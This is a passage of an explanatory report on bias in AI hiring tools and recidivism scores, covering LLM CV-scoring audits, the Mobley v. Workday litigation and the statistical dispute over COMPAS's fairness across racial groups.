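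Yes-or-no answers can hide differences in how a model scores candidates. In the same study, the model MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score for a software engineer's CV from 72.0 to 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications, yet it still shortlisted every version. A yes-or-no audit such as the one by Gao and colleagues could therefore miss a bias that changes scores but few shortlisting decisions.

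Roy and colleagues found no overall difference between Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and other surnames, but individual results could still differ widely. One model gave the same IT CV 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, while other pairs differed in the opposite direction. Such errors cancel out in an average but can still harm applicants who are scored too low.

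A single audit figure therefore applies only to the combination of model, prompt, names, jobs and answer format tested. Gao and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points for GPT-3.5-turbo, which accounts for chance in which postings they drew but not for how the result would have changed if they had asked for a score or included a job description. The disagreement over the same model's treatment of women suggests that the uncertainty from such design choices is much larger. A claim that "AI prefers white candidates", or Black ones, needs to hold up across several study designs before anyone relies on it.

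### When a recruiter sees the recommendation

Employers often say that a person makes the final decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested how well this protects against discrimination. They had 528 people choose between white, Black, Hispanic and Asian male job candidates with the help of simulated AI systems with different degrees of racial bias. Participants showed little bias when they chose without recommendations, but mirrored the system's bias when they received them. According to *BiasLab* (2026), they picked the candidates the system favoured up to 90% of the time.

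The researchers deliberately built those biases into the systems, so the experiment doesn't measure how biased real products are. It does suggest that a recruiter who reads the recommendation first will pass on much of any bias it contains. If recruiters judged some CVs before seeing any score, there would at least be human judgments to compare the scores with.

Software can also widen access. For *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman built a second model in addition to the conventional one, which would have selected fewer Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews. The second model gave extra points to applicants whose chances it could not predict well, typically because the company had interviewed few people like them. Interviewing such an applicant might lead to a hire, and the result also improves later predictions.

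On the company's past applications, this second model selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the human recruiters had, and the people it selected were more likely to be hired if interviewed. Both models learned from the same company's records, so the difference came from the goals the developers set for them.

### From prompts to products

Most of these experiments sent a short request directly to a general-purpose model. A commercial product may instead extract facts from the CV, reject people who lack a licence, rank the rest with an embedding model, and use a language model only to write a summary. The employer then sets a cutoff and decides who sees the score. Roy and colleagues therefore argue that an audit should cover the whole configured system. They found that the score which best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across models. An employer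 that switched models but kept its old cutoff could unintentionally change who gets an interview.

Estimates of the overall effect on workers don't account for any of this. VoxDev estimates that about 820,000 white women, 190,000 Black women and 150,000 Black men in the United States would be affected if employers used AI only for entry-level jobs. The calculation applies GPT-3.5's gaps at a cutoff of 80 to the national workforce. With one of the newer models from the Gao audit, some of those numbers could be close to zero or have the opposite sign.

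Applicants and researchers usually don't know which model a product uses, what instructions it receives or when the vendor last changed either. Kline and colleagues avoided this problem in the original field experiment by applying through the companies' own websites, so their results include the effects of both people and any software behind those sites. Racial gaps differed little between the outside firms that ran the sites. The researchers took this as a sign that screening algorithms did not explain why some companies discriminated more than others. But they published those results in 2022, before language models were common in hiring. Repeating the experiment at employers that now use them would test the complete product without requiring anyone to disclose a prompt.

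## Can job applicants hold screening software companies to account?

An applicant who suspects that screening software discriminates can sue the employer that used it. But she may have applied to a hundred employers without knowing which ones used the software or how they used it. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, tests whether applicants can instead sue the company that supplies the software. The judge has let the case go ahead, but no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. On March 9, 2027, the judge will hear arguments about whether applicants can sue as a group.

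### Mobley's rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man, born in 1974, who has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. The website AI Standard of Care reports that he has anxiety and depression. He sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at employers using its platform and been rejected every time. His *Notice of Motion and Motion for Conditional Certification of Collective Action* (Mobley, 2025) describes an application he sent at 12:55 a.m. one night in January 2022 and the rejection he received 55 minutes later.

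Four other applicants over 40 told similar stories. Jill Hughes, a medical writer with more than 28 years of experience, said she received rejections at times such as 2:40 on a Sunday morning. According to some of the emails, she didn't meet the minimum requirements, although she says she did.

Mobley alleges that the software could pick up his protected traits from proxies. As Fisher Phillips' *AI Workplace Screener Faces Bias Lawsuit* explains, his degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, could reveal his race, his graduation year could reveal his age, and personality tests could reveal his disabilities. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its software on employers' existing staff, which could reproduce past bias, much as Amazon's CVs may have. Workday disputes this, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*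 (2026), the Dayton radio station BIN 1340's summary of a Reuters report.

A rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that nobody read the application, but not that a model scored it. An employer might, for example, have set the software to reject anyone who answers "no" to a question about a licence, automatically and at any hour. The emails to Hughes about minimum requirements would also fit this explanation.

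A long run of rejections is also weaker evidence of discrimination than it sounds, because the chance of an offer varies a lot between people and jobs. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that average chance, only about one person in 2,700 would get no offers from 100 applications. With a 2% chance at each job, about 13% of people would get none, even without discrimination.

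### Three features, and who switches them on

The dispute now concerns three features, which Workday described in two court filings on November 10, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings.

- Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job posting and from the applicant's CV, and compares them. It reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or says that the result is pending or that it couldn't score the applicant.
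- Spotlight measures how well an application matches the job opening.
- Fetch searches for past applicants who might suit a new opening and suggests them to recruiters. Someone it passes over may never learn that the job existed.

Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. Workday says that two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software.

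Earlier in the case, the plaintiffs also alleged that the Workday Assessment Connector learns which kinds of candidates an employer disfavours and then recommends fewer of them. Workday's lawyers told the court that the Connector only links employers to other companies' tools, but offered no evidence for this at the time.

### Why a vendor might be liable

US job discrimination law is aimed mainly at employers, and Workday says it made none of the decisions Mobley complains about. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in early 2024 and ruled on an amended version that July. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she rejected one of its two main theories, that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. She accepted the other, that Workday could be an agent of its customers, because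 they had plausibly handed over to it part of an employer's traditional work, rejecting candidates and moving them forward.

Lin distinguished Workday's software from an ordinary spreadsheet because, on Mobley's account, the software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refuses to interview those above a cutoff, the spreadsheet's maker is not liable, because the employer chose the criterion. A vendor whose software only carries out the employer's rules therefore has a much better defence than one whose model produces its own ranking.

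The ruling came at a stage when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. Lin did not find that Workday had acted as anyone's agent, or that its software had rejected Mobley.

She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports. That left disparate impact, which doesn't require proof of intent. The EEOC supported him at this point, citing guidance on hiring software that it later deleted.

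Vendors face more direct liability under California law. In November 2025, Mobley asked to add three named plaintiffs, claims of sex discrimination and claims under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act. On June 22, 2026, Lin let the California claims proceed (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). The plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, and Lin held that this was enough of a connection to the state, even for applicants who live elsewhere. She also held that an agent is liable for its own conduct under this law, so Workday's liability doesn't depend on the employer's.

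In the same ruling, Lin dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and struck out the argument that Workday was liable as an employer because it had used the tools to hire its own staff. She did so because the plaintiffs hadn't obtained permission to add either, and she didn't decide how strong they were.

Workday also disputes that federal age discrimination law allows job applicants to bring disparate impact claims. Lin has ruled that it does, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a chronology of the case. Workday could still raise the question on appeal after a final judgment.

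### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join Mobley's age claim as a "collective". People must sign up to join a collective, whereas a class action normally covers everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that plaintiffs need little more than plausible allegations at this stage. Approval only means that the court notifies people who might want to join.

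The collective covers people who applied through Workday's platform from September 24, 2020 onwards and whom the software "denied" a recommendation. Lin defined this in three parts:

1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. The software reported that result to the employer, or rejected the applicant automatically.

Workday objected that nobody could meet this definition, because its software doesn't recommend anyone. Lin pointed out that the company's website advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations", and said a "low" score from Candidate Skills Match could count as a denial. She left the two sides to work out whether a "fair" or "good" score could count too.

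Applicants can join even if they weren't qualified for the jobs they wanted. They allege that they were harmed by having to compete on unequal terms, and a court can order a company to stop that without deciding who would have got each job. Qualifications could matter later, when the court decides who gets damages.

Workday also warned that the group could be enormous, since employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period covered. Lin replied, "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." The 1.1 billion figure covers all applicants and all reasons for rejection, so it is not a count of people the AI rejected, although some accounts of the case imply that it is.

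According to AI Standard of Care, the court extended the case to HiredScore's features on July 29, 2025. It also ordered Workday to name the employers that used its AI features (The Deep Dive, *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case*). More than 15,000 applicants signed up by the March 7, 2026 deadline.

The plaintiffs' lawyers nearly missed their chance to seek a class action. In January 2026, a week before their motion was due, they asked for another six months and blamed Workday for producing data late or incompletely. Lin said the evidence suggested that the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" and questioned whether they could represent a class.

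They filed the motion on September 14, 2026, proposing nationwide classes for claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday says the classes would include millions of applicants at hundreds of employers.

### Proving that the software scored someone

On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed the class action and asked Lin to break up the age collective. It argues that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who joined, "there is no evidence" that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. The plaintiffs claimed in 2025 that every application sent through a myworkday.com address goes through Workday's screening. If employers have to switch the features on, as Workday says, that claim is wrong, and an applicant can't tell from the address whether a model scored her.

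By Workday's count, the plaintiffs' accounts cover 112 employers that had switched on at least one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that hadn't, so fewer than one in five of these employers used the features. Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups of employers.

That comparison shows that a rejection is poor evidence that an applicant was scored, but it is much weaker evidence that the features are fair. Most applications fail with or without AI, and people who join a lawsuit about rejections will naturally report them. Testing for disparate impact requires comparing older and younger applicants at employers that used the features.

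Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not make this comparison, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. Even if all 15,000 had received low scores, that would prove little without the scores of people under 40. When Lin approved the collective, she expected that graduation years or work histories could often stand in for age, but these only help if the plaintiffs also have them for younger applicants.

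Workday also says the expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. Bot Mutiny's account of the filings includes no selection rates by race or sex, the figures that would matter most for the other proposed classes. The account presents Workday's side, and none of these arguments is a finding by the court.

The plaintiffs lack evidence partly because the court has refused to make Workday hand over two important kinds of it. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes the ruling by Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler on May 29, 2026. The first kind is the results of Workday's bias tests, which Beeler held were confidential because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. Workday had mentioned the tests in a public "AI Fact Sheet", but she decided that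 this didn't oblige it to reveal the results. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, whose law firm advises employers, recommend that other companies put their lawyers in charge of bias testing so that they can keep the results confidential too.

Workday did have to give the plaintiffs the historical data underlying its bias audits, according to lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright cited by PYMNTS, a business news site. Beeler also ordered the company to produce reports on the make-up of its workforce, because it uses the same tools in its own hiring.

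The other refusal concerned the records of people who applied to Workday's customers. Workday stores these records, but the customers own them under their contracts, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). The contracts let Workday release records under a court order. In 2025 Lin had thought that this provision would probably let Workday supply what was needed to notify applicants. Beeler held that the provision didn't give Workday legal control over the records, so Workday didn't have to produce them as evidence.

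Workday has the records but says it doesn't control them. The plaintiffs can instead demand them one by one from the employers that own them, but some of those employers won't hand them over and told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the two sides to find a solution, but they haven't yet found one.

Workday argues more broadly that the features work differently at each employer and that recruiters there make the decisions, so a court would have to examine its role job by job. The plaintiffs respond that one system can put older people at a disadvantage overall even if its effects vary between employers. Lin accepted this argument provisionally in 2025 and will now judge it against the evidence, by a stricter standard.

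Mills (2026) points out in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that the collective will break up into individual suits if Workday wins on the age claim. Few people could afford the experts and subpoenas needed to fight such a suit over a job they might not have got anyway. Workday would therefore be fairly safe from these suits, even though it could still be held liable.

### The Eightfold suit

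The plaintiffs in another lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, are trying to avoid this problem by demanding that applicants be able to see their scores. They sued Eightfold, another hiring software company, in 2026 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law best known for governing credit bureaus and background checks. The law requires an employer to get an applicant's written permission before obtaining a "consumer report" on her, and to give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. She can also ask the company that compiled the report to show her what it holds and to correct mistakes. The plaintiffs argue that hidden applicant scores are consumer reports, which would give applicants the same rights over them.

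This approach has a big advantage over Mobley's, because the plaintiffs would need to show that the company produced reports covered by the law and failed to meet its obligations, but not that the scores disadvantage any group. Winning would let applicants find out that they had been scored, which many of Mobley's co-plaintiffs can't do, but it wouldn't establish that the scores were biased.

Much depends on whether a company like Eightfold resembles a credit bureau. The law covers businesses that assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. A vendor can argue that it only provides a tool that employers use to assess their own applicants. That argument is weaker if the vendor adds information from outside the application, because the employer then receives information the applicant never gave it. In October 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills,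 2026) still listed the case among those testing how far vendors' obligations extend.

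## Is COMPAS biased against Black defendants?

Anyone can compare the COMPAS scores of different groups, because journalists obtained the scores of thousands of defendants in Florida, looked up which of them the police had arrested again, and put the data online. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* have been unable to make this kind of comparison because they don't have the scores in their case.

After ten years of reanalysis, there is little disagreement about the main numbers. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS rated 45% of the Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants. However, Black and white defendants with the same score went on to have new arrests at roughly the same rate. Because a larger share of the Black defendants had new arrests, it is nearly impossible for a score to treat the groups equally in both respects. Whether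 COMPAS is biased therefore depends on what a fair score should equalise, and on whether arrests are a fair measure of crime.

### How COMPAS works

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, a private company now called Equivant, developed the COMPAS recidivism scales for people under supervision after a conviction, such as those on probation. Some courts and jails also adopted the scales for decisions earlier in a case. Broward County, Florida, mainly used COMPAS to help decide whom to release before trial.

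The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*. The defendant answers some of them, and the rest come from criminal records. In Broward County, most defendants were assessed on the day they were jailed or the day after. The software then produced at least three scores for each person: the risk of any new offence, the risk of a violent offence, and the risk of missing court.

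COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 and labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The scores are ranks, so a 7 does not mean a 70% chance of a new offence.

Northpointe has disclosed that the inputs include education and employment, but it keeps the formula secret, which was an issue in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) describes the model as closely resembling a logistic regression, the method in the Amazon example. Race is not an input, but prior arrests, education and employment can act as proxies for it.

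Risk scores were already common in 2016, when judges in nine states, including Arizona, Virginia and Wisconsin, received some kind of risk assessment at sentencing. In 2026, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai still describe COMPAS as widely used.

### What ProPublica found

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, began with two arrests for petty theft. Brisha Borden, who is Black and was 18, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter. She had a record of juvenile misdemeanours, and COMPAS gave her a risk score of 8. Vernon Prater, who is white and was 41, had shoplifted tools. He had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and COMPAS gave him a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

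Two cases can't show a pattern, so the reporters asked Broward County for its data. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they obtained 2013 and 2014 scores for 18,610 people and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and birth date. About 4% of the 400 matches they checked were wrong.

The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. Northpointe also uses a two-year period. The main comparison covered 7,214 people. The reporters treated both medium and high scores as a flag because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in those scores than in low ones.

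| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants about twice as often as white defendants. Among defendants who were arrested again, it failed to flag white defendants much more often than Black defendants.

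COMPAS predicts arrests, but not very well. In the study, it classified 65% of defendants correctly. The figure of 61%, often quoted as its accuracy, is its positive predictive value, meaning that 61% of all the defendants it flagged had a new arrest. Angwin and colleagues called the score "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip", but if a coin had decided whom to flag, only about 45% of the flagged defendants would have had a new arrest. Of the people flagged for violence, 20% had a new arrest for a violent crime, compared with 11% of everyone in that sample.

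ProPublica also ran a regression that controlled for age, sex, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person was arrested again. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, and 77% more likely to get a medium or high violence score.

The 45% figure applies only to a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences who is charged with a felony and not arrested again. His chance of a medium or high score, calculated from ProPublica's coefficients, is about 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black. With five prior offences, the chances are about 45% and 57%, so a Black man is only 26% more likely to get such a score.

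This is evidence of a gap between fairly similar people, but it doesn't show that COMPAS penalises race itself, because the regression left out factors that COMPAS uses, such as jobs and education. Age had a larger effect than race. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as those aged 25 to 45 to get a medium or high score, which probably explains part of the difference between Borden's and Prater's scores.

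One of ProPublica's clearest findings was that a high-risk COMPAS rating meant a lower risk for women than for men, but this got much less attention than its findings on race. Of the defendants rated high risk, 47.5% of the women and 61.2% of the men had a new arrest within two years. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

### The replies

Northpointe objected to ProPublica's choice of measure and instead compared positive predictive values, the share of flagged defendants who were arrested again. This matters more to a judge looking at a flagged defendant. In ProPublica's data, the share was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so by this measure COMPAS was slightly harsher on white defendants. Northpointe also complained that ProPublica hadn't reported overall accuracy by race, which was similar: 64% for Black defendants and 67%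 for white defendants.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, made a broader case in a federal journal on probation. They checked whether COMPAS was calibrated, a standard test for bias in educational testing. These are the shares of defendants with a new arrest in each of COMPAS's risk categories:

| COMPAS rating | White defendants | Black defendants |
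| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

The rates are close, and where they differ, Black defendants were arrested slightly more often than white defendants with the same rating. Flores and colleagues found that adding race to a defendant's score, age and sex did not significantly improve their predictions. The rates differed more for violent crime, where 47% of high-risk Black defendants and 38% of high-risk white defendants had a new arrest. So if arrests are the right outcome to measure, COMPAS did not overstate the risk of Black defendants relative to white defendants, and may have slightly understated it.

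"False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses" makes criticisms of ProPublica's methods that vary in quality. It points out that Northpointe hadn't designed the recidivism scales for people awaiting trial. That is a good argument against Broward County's using them on such people, but it doesn't make ProPublica wrong about how the scores worked there.

They also objected to combining medium and high scores. But when they counted only high scores as a flag, the false positive rates were 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white ones, a larger ratio than before. ProPublica had found nearly the same result with this method.

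Flores and colleagues had a stronger objection to ProPublica's separate claim that a high score distinguishes risky from less risky defendants better if they are white than if they are Black. ProPublica's evidence for this fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, which is a weak result for a sample of more than 10,000.

Lowenkamp worked for the Administrative Office of the US Courts, which has its own risk assessment tool. He and his co-authors said they weren't endorsing COMPAS or the use of risk scores at sentencing. They worried that a mistaken charge of bias would discredit risk assessment in general, which they saw as a way to send fewer people to prison.

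### The error in the data

Three years later, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Barenstein (2019) plotted when defendants were scored and found a mistake that both sides had missed. The data included 998 people scored after April 1, 2014, all of whom had a new arrest. ProPublica's records ended around April 1, 2016, so none of these people could have been followed for a full two years.

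ProPublica kept every defendant it could observe for two years, but it also kept defendants it had observed for less time if they had been arrested again. For example, if the county scored two men in November 2014, too late to be observed for two years, and the police arrested only one of them again in 2015, ProPublica kept that man and dropped the other. This raised the share of defendants with a new arrest from 36.2% to 45.1%.

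| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |

The false positive rates didn't change, because they depend only on people without a new arrest, and the mistake added no such people. The false negative rates hardly changed, because COMPAS had flagged about the same share of the 998 extra people as of the others with new arrests.

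ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. The correction does more to weaken the case for COMPAS's accuracy, because Northpointe and Flores et al. had used the same faulty data. In the corrected data, 52% of the defendants whom COMPAS flagged had a new arrest, down from 61%, and fewer than half of the flagged white defendants did.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that an equation links the measures ProPublica and Northpointe preferred. In a group of N defendants with base rate p, pN have a new arrest. The software correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR, the false negative rate, is the share it misses. The other (1 − p)N have no new arrest, and the software wrongly flags (1 − p)N × FPR of them, where FPR is the false positive rate.

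The number of wrong flags divided by the number of correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV, where PPV is the positive predictive value, so

((1 − p) × FPR) / (p × (1 − FNR)) = (1 − PPV)/PPV

Solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

ProPublica's original figures fit this equation, as any set of counts must:

- For Black defendants, p = 0.51, PPV = 0.63 and FNR = 0.28, so FPR = 0.51/0.49 × 0.37/0.63 × 0.72, or about 0.44.
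- For white defendants, p = 0.39, PPV = 0.59 and FNR = 0.477, so FPR = 0.39/0.61 × 0.41/0.59 × 0.523, or about 0.23.

Suppose Northpointe improved the score so that both groups had a positive predictive value of 0.63 and a false negative rate of 0.28. The false positive rate would still be 0.44 for Black defendants, but about 0.27 (0.39/0.61 × 0.37/0.63 × 0.72) for white defendants. The difference in base rates alone would produce this gap of 17 percentage points.

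Equalising the error rates instead would make a flag mean different things for Black and white defendants. If COMPAS flagged 32% of the defendants in each group who had no new arrest and missed 37% of those who did, which are roughly its overall rates, 67% of flagged Black defendants would have a new arrest, compared with 56% of flagged white defendants. A judge who knew this would have a reason to take a flag more seriously when the defendant was Black.

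The equation leaves some choice about which error rate differs. A designer could keep the positive predictive value at 0.63 and lower the Black false positive rate to match the white rate of 0.27, but the software would then miss 56% of the Black defendants who had new arrests, compared with 28% of the white ones. Some imbalance was therefore inevitable in Broward County, though not the particular pattern that occurred.

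Chouldechova's equation applies to a single cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for a whole scale of scores between 0 and 1 that are meant as probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, a share v of the people with score v have the outcome.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
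- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

They prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Suppose both balance conditions hold, with an average score of x for people without the outcome and y for people with it. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate p, so p = (1 − p)x + py. This rearranges to p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). Since x and y are the same for both groups, p must be too. The only exception is x = 0 and y = 1, where everyone without the outcome scores 0 and everyone with it scores 1, which is perfect prediction.

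Requiring the three conditions to hold only approximately does not help much. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come very close to meeting all three only when the situation is very close to one of the two exceptions. The theorem also covers a judge who estimates risk without any software, so scrapping COMPAS would not avoid the conflict.

Other recidivism models show the same pattern. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (Joshi, 2025) trained four models on National Institute of Justice data. Among people who did not reoffend, the models wrongly flagged Black people 4 to 9 percentage points more often than white people. But among people the models had cleared, Black people reoffended 1 to 5 points more often than white people. Joshi's significance tests treat overlapping rounds of training as independent, so they overstate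 how certain these gaps are.

### Do unequal error rates show bias?

The theorem shows that the fairness criteria can't all be met at once, but not which one to give up. Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and others have argued that differences in false positive rates are a poor test of bias. They explain the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates by the larger share of Black defendants with high scores, which they attribute partly to more prior arrests, in a passage quoted by Cofone and Khern-am-nuai.

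In an invented example, two groups each have 200 people. In group A, 100 people have a 60% chance of being arrested again and 100 have a 20% chance. In group B, 50 people have a 60% chance and 150 have a 20% chance. The software estimates each person's chance exactly and flags everyone whose chance is 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, new arrest | 60 | 30 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 40 | 20 |
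| Not flagged, new arrest | 20 | 30 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 80 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 14% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 50% |

The software treats people with the same risk identically, yet its error rates look much like those of COMPAS. These rates can also improve without anyone being better off. If the police brought in another 100 people from group A with a 20% risk, 80 of them would have no new arrest, and the false positive rate would fall from 33% to 20%, even though the software would still have wrongly flagged the same 40 people.

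Calibration is an incomplete test too. Suppose a developer deletes the input that distinguishes the two halves of group A. All 200 people in the group now get a score of 40%, which is correct on average, so the score is still calibrated. If the court then flags everyone at 40% or above, it flags all of group A, including the 100 low-risk people, and still only the 50 riskiest people in group B. Someone who wanted to discriminate could do this deliberately, and a calibration check would not reveal it. So even if COMPAS is calibrated, it might have cleared more low-risk Black defendants with better inputs.

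Error rates matter more directly for how the score affects people. Chouldechova considered a policy in which everyone who is flagged gets a longer penalty. Among people who would not have a new arrest, the average difference between the groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag added 30 days in jail, Black defendants with no new arrest would serve about 13 extra days on average, and white defendants with no new arrest about 7. This gap would exist even if COMPAS had estimated everyone's risk correctly.

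This depends on what the court does with a high score. If a high score brings help, such as drug treatment or job training, the defendants who lose out are those who needed it but scored low. Among defendants who were later arrested again, COMPAS had given low scores to a larger share of white defendants than Black defendants. How much a high score changes judges' decisions in practice is a separate question.

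The false positive gap is probably best understood as a measure of who bears the burden when courts detain people based on predicted risk. It is weaker evidence that Northpointe built the score badly. Megan Stevenson, whom Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also quote, goes further and argues that anyone troubled by the gap should question restricting people's liberty because of risk at all, whether a judge or a formula estimates it.

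### Arrests are not crimes

All of these comparisons use new arrests to measure reoffending, and that measure is biased if the police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct.

There is good evidence that arrests are racially biased, at least for some crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a meta-analysis that found very consistent evidence that police are more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. They also cite survey data in which Black people make up an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of those arrested for drug offenses.

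Suppose that half the people in each of the invented groups commit a crime, and that the police arrest 80% of the offenders in group A and 60% of those in group B. This would produce the groups' base rates of 40% and 30%. The score would still be perfectly calibrated for arrests, even though both groups offend at the same rate, and no test based on arrests alone could detect the problem.

The biggest weakness in the defence of COMPAS is that it uses arrests to measure reoffending. Flores and colleagues accept that the justice system may be biased, but they argue that different arrest rates reflect "the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system, not assessment bias". That would be a reasonable answer if judges wanted to predict arrests, but a judge deciding whether to release someone presumably wants to know whether that person will commit a crime, especially a violent one.

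A biased label also affects ProPublica's error rates. If the police miss more white offenders, more of the white defendants counted as false positives actually reoffended. The true false positive rate for white defendants would then be lower than 23.5%, and the racial gap could be larger than ProPublica measured.

Nobody knows how much of the difference in base rates comes from policing. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say there is no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, citing studies of violent crime that control for factors such as neighbourhood and socioeconomic conditions. Such controls help explain why two groups' rates differ, but they don't remove the effects of poverty from a group's base rate.

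ProPublica's figures for violent crime suggest that drug enforcement isn't the whole explanation for the racial differences. The police probably have less discretion over robbery than over marijuana possession, yet the differences don't shrink for violent arrests. About 14% of Black defendants and 9% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent crime, and the false positive rates were 38% and 18%. This evidence is far from conclusive, because the base rates contain the same error that Barenstein found and arrests for violence may be biased too. Removing drug offences from the label would be sensible anyway, but these figures suggest it wouldn't eliminate the gap.

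### Does race cause higher scores?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also claim to have causal evidence that being Black raises a defendant's COMPAS score. They compared Black defendants with other defendants who had similar recorded characteristics and found that the Black defendants' scores were 12% to 19% higher, depending on the method.

A comparison like this isolates the effect of race only if it accounts for everything else that affects the score and differs between the groups. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they controlled for criminal history. However, their list of variables includes age, sex, marital status, language, and legal and custody status, but no count of prior arrests or convictions and nothing about employment or education.

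Prior offences are the most obvious alternative explanation. In ProPublica's regression, each one raised the odds of a medium or high score by about 31%. ProPublica's estimate is better evidence of a racial gap than the newer one because it took prior offences into account, even though ProPublica didn't call it causal.

Their second finding is that AI models amplify the bias in their training data. They trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS dataset, and its predictions differed more by race than the data did. But these training data are the scores that COMPAS gave to people in Broward County. The data that Northpointe used to build COMPAS are not public, so this experiment can't show whether COMPAS amplified any bias in them.

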